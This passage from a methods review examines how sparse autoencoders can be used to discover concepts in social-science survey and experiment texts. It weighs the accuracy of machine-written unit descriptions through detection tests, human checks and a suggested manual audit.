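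Carlson proves that this works in large samples even with far more concepts than participants, as long as k stays small. In his simulations, the guarantee held in all but the smallest samples.

In the inflation experiment, 162 concepts passed with k set to 5, and the guarantee implies that probably no more than four of them are false. With k set to 1, 106 passed.

In the fourth step, a language model describes only the concepts that passed, based on the answers in the study that activate each one most strongly. Carlson then tests each description on the answers he had set aside and focuses on those that do well.

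#### What the method replicated and added

The method recovered the main result of the inflation experiment without using the hand-coded categories. A unit described as "words like 'consumer,' 'demand,' 'spending'" increased in frequency by nearly as much as the hand-coded explanation did.

The second result was different. Several units about the Russia-Ukraine war and international actors became significantly less common, but none specifically about energy did. Carlson suggests that the treatment moved people's attention from global causes to domestic ones, which is plausible because Russia's invasion had just worsened the energy crisis. But a hand-coded category can combine many ways of mentioning energy, while an SAE may spread them over several units, each too rare to pass a strict test, so the lack of a significant energy unit does not contradict the original finding.

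Carlson also reports effects that the hand coding had missed. Participants who read about pent-up demand more often mentioned greed and Joe Biden taking office, although neither was in the text. He suggests that a story about the American economy may have strengthened domestic explanations that people already believed.

He applied the same steps to a second experiment by Andre and colleagues and to two other published studies:

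| Experiment | Texts | Concepts tested | Findings with k = 1 | Findings with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues, expert explanations | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Andre and colleagues, news articles | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, reasons for dissent | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Noy and Zhang, emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the second inflation experiment, participants chose to read a news article about either inflation or tourist attractions in Miami. As in the original analysis, those who read about inflation later wrote more about supply and demand. The method also detected that they mentioned labour shortages more often, which the original study had not reported. With k set to 1, the method produced only three findings, including one about "a" or "an" before the word "result", so nearly all the interesting findings required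 the more permissive setting.

Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge someone who takes an unpopular position. Participants saw a tweet by a person who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The person had joined either before or after reading an article that supported the campaign, and participants explained why they thought the person had joined. The original analysis counted phrases of up to three words and found that when the person had read the article first, participants used more phrases related to it. Carlson found the same, including a rise of 14.8 percentage points in references to the *Washington Post*. He also found more mentions of academic credentials and of being persuaded, two explanations that Bursztyn and colleagues had investigated in separate experiments.

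Noy and Zhang (2023) gave half of their participants access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for a professional writing task. Those with access worked faster and got higher marks for quality. Carlson studied the emails that managers and human resources staff wrote. ChatGPT increased the use of "I hope this email finds you well" and of reassuring language, and reduced exclamation marks and informal words such as "get". Carlson says these changes may help explain why the marks rose, but he does not test whether emails with more reassuring language got higher marks.

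The email results need the most caution because they come from only 138 texts. They may also partly reflect length. If people with ChatGPT wrote longer emails, more units would respond at least once, regardless of the emails' content. Carlson cut every text to 1,500 characters, which limits this problem, but emails under that limit can still differ in length.

The findings also overlap, so counting them overstates how many separate things a treatment changed. In the dissent study, all five findings that passed the strictest test were about citing or reading the article.

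Carlson emphasises that the procedure leaves researchers few choices and so few chances to search for a convenient result. They still choose the SAE, the layer of the language model, the value of k and the cut-off for a good description. He notes that researchers can register these choices in advance, although he did not. Anyone can rerun the analysis with different choices in about an hour, much faster than recoding the answers by hand.

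### The case for using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Meanwhile, other researchers were becoming less enthusiastic about SAEs. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE units did no better than those that used the language model's original vectors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE, both for detecting whether a text contained a concept and for making a model write about a chosen subject. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

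Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks begin with a known concept. A researcher looking for speeches about student loans can ask a language model about student loans or train a classifier on examples. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because its units imperfectly summarize the original vector and cannot contain more information than it does.

Finding which concepts distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches is a different task, because the researcher does not yet know which concepts to test. An SAE gives her a long list of candidates to compare with the outcome. These may include familiar concepts whose relevance she had not guessed, such as surprise as a predictor of clicks on headlines.

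The distinction explains the pattern of results well and fits Pew Research Center's conclusion that topic models are good for exploring a collection but poor at classifying documents. However, two of the distinction's proponents, Movva and Peng, led the development of HypotheSAEs. The distinction also does not show that an SAE is the best tool for discovery. Language models can propose concepts too, and ExperiGen's results suggest that they can now propose more good ones than SAEs can. An SAE cannot reveal a concept that none of its units represents.

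This argument matters for measurement because a concept is known once a researcher has found it, and other methods are then likely to detect it better than the SAE unit that revealed it. HypotheSAEs therefore has a language model apply each description to new texts before testing it. Carlson tests the units first and describes them later. If a unit is described as "words expressing greed" but half the answers that activate it are about something else, the treatment may well have affected the unit, but the claim that it made people talk more about greed could be wrong.

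## Tests of whether machine-written concept descriptions are accurate

A reader can check a topic's label against the topic words printed beside it. For a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), she often has only the concept description, a phrase that a language model wrote after processing a few texts. If that phrase is wrong, as it could be in Carlson's finding about greed, she gets a clear but false account of the data.

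### The detection test

The usual check comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). A second language model, the judge, receives a description and a text and predicts whether the text activates the unit. The researcher already knows from the SAE whether it does, so she can mark each prediction right or wrong.

In a related test called fuzzing, a judge sees a text with certain words marked and decides whether they all fit the description. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, the judge should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

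A detection test measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the description.

Suppose a unit responds to household debt of every kind, including mortgages and medical bills, and responds most strongly to student loans. A language model given only the ten strongest examples describes it as "discussion of student loans". Here are invented results for 1,000 speeches:

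| | Unit responds | Unit does not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says the description fits | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Judge says it does not fit | 73 | 897 | 970 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 27/30, or 90%, but recall is only 27%. The description fits the strongest examples perfectly but does not fit almost three-quarters of the speeches that activate the unit. An analyst who relied on the description would report that 10% of speeches discuss student loans, although the judge found that only 3% do.

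The choice of test texts can hide this error. On the ten strongest examples and ten unrelated speeches, the judge would probably make no mistakes. On all 1,000 speeches it is right 92% of the time, but a judge that always answered "no" would be right 90%. If half the test speeches activated the unit, accuracy would fall to about 63%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in description scores to choices about the procedure.

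Low recall also undermines the guarantee behind HypotheSAEs, which depends on the smaller of precision and recall. Here the smaller is 0.27, so the description's link with an outcome could differ from the unit's by up to 81 percentage points.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in real units from a model that sorts news articles by subject. One unit responded most strongly to text about nuclear weapons and more weakly to text about international conflict more broadly, including troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. They say such differences are common.

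Some newer tests cover the whole range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that divides a unit's activations into four equal groups by strength and samples from each. It adds random texts that do not activate the unit, and harder texts that activate a similar unit but not this one. Two language models judge each other's descriptions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge predicts how strongly each text activates the unit, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strength groups.

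### Carlson's scores and their margins of error

Carlson treats a description's score as an estimate for a particular population, such as people who might answer a survey about inflation. He sets aside 10% to 20% of the texts, has Claude Sonnet write descriptions from the others, and has a smaller model, Gemma 4, judge the texts he set aside. If the judge is right on a proportion p of m texts, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

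p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / m)

The judge can misapply a good description, so Carlson treats the score as a conservative estimate of the description's quality. The same test works for descriptions written by people, and would show if a researcher had chosen a flattering phrase that the data did not support.

Carlson calls a finding well interpreted if its description scores above 0.75, roughly the median that Paulo and colleagues reported for descriptions written by Claude. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also reports a median accuracy of 0.75. At least 71 distinct findings from Carlson's first inflation experiment scored above 0.75. In the second experiment, none of the three findings from the strictest statistical test did.

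He also applied the method to a survey by Stantcheva in which Americans completed the sentence "High inflation is caused by...". A unit described as "economic crisis, recession, and COVID-related economic causes" scored 0.723, narrowly missing the cut-off. He set aside 15% of the answers for testing and analysed the other 428, which implies a test sample of about 75. The interval around 0.723 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.82, so the true score could be above or below the cut-off. The ChatGPT emails left only about 35 texts for testing, which makes the margin even wider.

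Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare concepts, because Carlson tests descriptions on ordinary answers without balancing the sample. If a unit seldom responds, a useless description that the judge never applies would still have high accuracy. Precision and recall would be much more informative for rare concepts. Carlson defines both but reports accuracy because that is the usual practice.

In Carlson's procedure, the variable also doesn't quite match its name. The variable is 1 if a unit responds to any token, however weakly, but the description is based only on the ten answers that activate the unit most strongly, as in the student loans example. In the inflation survey, a unit described as "first-person expressions of uncertainty or ignorance" responded to more than a third of answers, and Carlson suggests that many Americans are unsure what causes inflation. That interpretation depends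 on whether the answers that activate the unit weakly also express uncertainty.

### Ready-made descriptions and new kinds of text

Many published SAEs come with a description for every unit. Carlson says these descriptions are usually poor for data unlike the text the SAE was trained on, and he writes new ones from the texts under study. He gives no figures comparing the two sets.

Jiang and colleagues mostly reused existing descriptions, but they rewrote 200 when comparing chatbots and 50 when studying how OpenAI's models had changed. They also relabelled every pair of units in one test of co-occurring concepts and all the units in one search experiment. They do not report how many of the old descriptions were wrong, so these numbers indicate where they thought accuracy mattered but don't give an error rate. Rewriting improved searches on collections similar to the texts they used to write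 the new descriptions.

Yet another of their tests gives some reason to doubt Carlson's claim. They took 100 units that each responded to more than 10% of the texts in a collection, kept the original descriptions, and had a language model decide which texts fitted. They did this for general internet text, biology abstracts and answers from GPT-5, and scored each unit by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

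F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It would be 0.42 for the student loans description, despite its 90% precision. The scores were similarly distributed across the three collections, and Jiang and colleagues call the descriptions "fairly robust" to a change of subject matter.

The descriptions may still be inaccurate, since they could be equally mediocre everywhere. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better scores will need more fundamental changes to SAEs. The test also left out rare units, which may include the specific concepts a social scientist cares about. Because new descriptions are cheap, it makes sense to write them from the texts under study, and to test descriptions whether they are new or existing.

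### What people find when they check

Few researchers have had people check descriptions against texts, and their studies are small. None appears to involve social scientists checking units on texts from their own field.

In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each judged 50 units. For each unit, they read a description and two texts with similar meanings, then picked the text they thought activated the unit. With descriptions from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 (87%), compared with 50% for guessing. Good descriptions can therefore help people make fairly fine distinctions. But choosing between two texts is easier than deciding whether a single text fits a description, and the best method was the one the paper introduces.

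*C²R* (2026) tested whether a language model can adequately replace human judges. Three people wrote descriptions and predicted activations for 30 units, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini matched their answers 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and model scores was lower, at 0.74. Agreement on individual texts can be very high simply because most answers are "no", so the correlation is probably the better guide to whether people and the model would rank descriptions similarly. A correlation of 0.74 supports using a language model for a first pass over many units.

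Some units also fail to activate on texts that resemble their real examples, a fault that better descriptions cannot fix. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new texts resembling those that activate a unit, and some of the new texts failed to activate it. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, compared 62 of the texts that failed with the unit's real examples and rated 79% "indistinguishable" from them. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate the unit. They rated all 16 texts written for other units as unrelated or only weakly related, which shows that they could recognize texts that did not match.

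Units can therefore miss texts that people would certainly count. The 79% does not show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately selected failures. But an analyst who checks only the texts that activate a unit will never find the ones it misses.

#### The SAEfarer pilot

Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, lets people interpret units themselves instead of providing machine-written descriptions. Users read snippets that activate a unit, see how the unit relates to a classifier's predictions and mistakes, and can type in their own text to see whether it activates the unit.

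Five PhD students who worked on interpretable machine learning took part in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and practice questions, they spent 30 minutes exploring a model that classified news as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 6,144 units. The researchers suggested questions, such as which units were associated with the model's mistakes, but let the students explore freely.

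The students gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100 ("good") and found its rankings of units helpful, but their complaints are more relevant here. Several wanted to read whole articles because the snippets did not give enough context to work out what a unit meant. When a user copied a snippet into the test box, the unit sometimes responded differently because words outside the snippet had affected the original activation. Some units had no clear meaning, and one student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

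The pilot did not measure whether the students' interpretations were correct, so it cannot be used to compare the accuracy of human and machine-written descriptions. It suggests, however, that anyone checking a unit needs the full text. Some of these specialists had difficulty without it, and a language model writing descriptions from short excerpts may well have the same problem.

### High scores from untrained networks

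A description can pass a detection test even if the unit reflects nothing that a language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights. In many settings, the units' descriptions scored about as well as those from trained networks. This held across a wide range of model sizes in Pythia, a family of open language models.

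This is probably because even a random network gives different words different vectors. A unit can then respond to one word, such as "consumer", and the description "the word 'consumer'" will predict its activations very well. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those from a randomised network and measuring how abstract the units are.

This is a serious problem for researchers who want to understand a language model. A social scientist studying texts can still use a unit that reliably detects a word as a measure of that word, but she could have counted the word without an SAE. Several of Carlson's findings are of this kind, including the unit for "a" or "an" before "result". If a short keyword list predicts a unit's activations as well as its description does, the analyst should use the keywords, which anyone can check. An SAE is more useful when its units respond to the same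 idea expressed in different words.

### Concepts spread over several units

The detection test examines one unit at a time, but some concepts may be spread across several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and dates. A language model's vectors for these concepts lie along curves or surfaces, known as manifolds, on which nearby points have similar meanings. For example, the vectors for days of the week form a loop.

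Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. None represented a concept such as the calendar year with a small, fixed group of units. Many overlapping units each covered part of the concept. Some responded to the last digit of the year, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting units in isolation can produce a spurious interpretation, as might happen if an analyst looked at only one of the digit units.

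Political position is a likely example in social science, and political bias was one of the concepts found to be spread across units. Suppose one unit responds to mildly conservative statements and another to strongly conservative ones. If an experiment makes people's answers more conservative, the first unit could respond less often and the second more often. If the first unit's description were just "conservative opinions", someone who reported only that unit would wrongly conclude that the answers had become less conservative, even if the description had scored well.

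The proposed remedy is to interpret groups of units. Finding the groups is difficult because units that cover different parts of a concept may rarely be active together. Bhalla and colleagues use a model from physics, the Ising model, which gives each pattern of active and inactive units a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J(i,j) × s(i) × s(j) + Σ h(i) × s(i))

The first sum runs over pairs of units, and s(i) is 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it is not. The number h(i) accounts for how common the unit is. J(i,j) is positive if units i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other units. A strong link of either sign suggests that two units belong to the same concept. In a test on days, colours and temperature, these links separated the concepts much better than the cosines between the units' directions. But Bhalla and colleagues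 call the method a workaround and warn that units with mixed meanings make it unreliable.

Carlson replies that units can overlap and still cover the important concepts between them. This is a good defence of using SAEs to discover that something changed, but it is less helpful for saying what changed or by how much, because each unit may capture only part of the effect. He does combine units that have identical ready-made descriptions, but this relies on descriptions he considers poor.

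### An audit that an analyst could run

Before publishing a finding that depends on a unit, an analyst could check it by hand as follows:

1. Fix the description and the activation level that counts as a response. Set aside the texts used to write the description.
2. Sample texts from each quarter of the activation range, along with random texts that do not activate the unit.
3. Have two people read each text in full and decide independently whether it fits the description, without knowing the unit's value.
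4. Measure their agreement with a statistic such as kappa. If it is low, rewrite the description and start again with new texts.
5. Settle the disagreements, then estimate how many texts in the whole collection the unit counts wrongly or misses.

Suppose a unit described as "discussion of student loans" responds to 800 of 10,000 speeches, and the two readers reach these invented results:

| Activation | Speeches in the collection | Speeches read | Fit the description |
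|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 200 | 25 | 24 |
| Second quarter | 200 | 25 | 20 |
| Third quarter | 200 | 25 | 12 |
| Weakest quarter | 200 | 25 | 4 |
| None | 9,200 | 100 | 3 |

Of the 800 speeches that activate the unit, about 480 fit the description and 320 do not. An estimated 3% of the other 9,200 speeches, or 276, fit the description but do not activate the unit. The total that fit is therefore about 756, which is close to 800 only because the number of speeches wrongly included is close to the number missed.

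The analyst could count only the stronger half of the activations. Then 88% of the counted speeches would fit the description, but the count would miss more than half of the speeches about student loans. She could also read more speeches that do not activate the unit, because finding three misses in 100 leaves a plausible range of 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 60 to 780 missed speeches. Adding texts that activate a similar unit would help reveal confusions, but she would have to report them separately or weight them because they are not a random sample.

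A researcher who compares groups should estimate the errors separately for each group. In Carlson's first inflation experiment, the unit described as "words expressing greed, excess desire, or entitlement" might also respond to phrases about excess demand, which the treated participants had read about the day before. Reading the answers that activated the unit in each group would show whether this happened, which the overall score cannot show.

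Judging two hundred texts per unit is manageable for one or two central findings. For all 162 findings in the first inflation experiment, each person would have to make 32,400 judgments, so a language model would have to make most of them, with people checking a sample. But the main analysis of that experiment included only 758 answers, so for the few concepts that matter most, two people could code every answer and use their codes in place of the unit.
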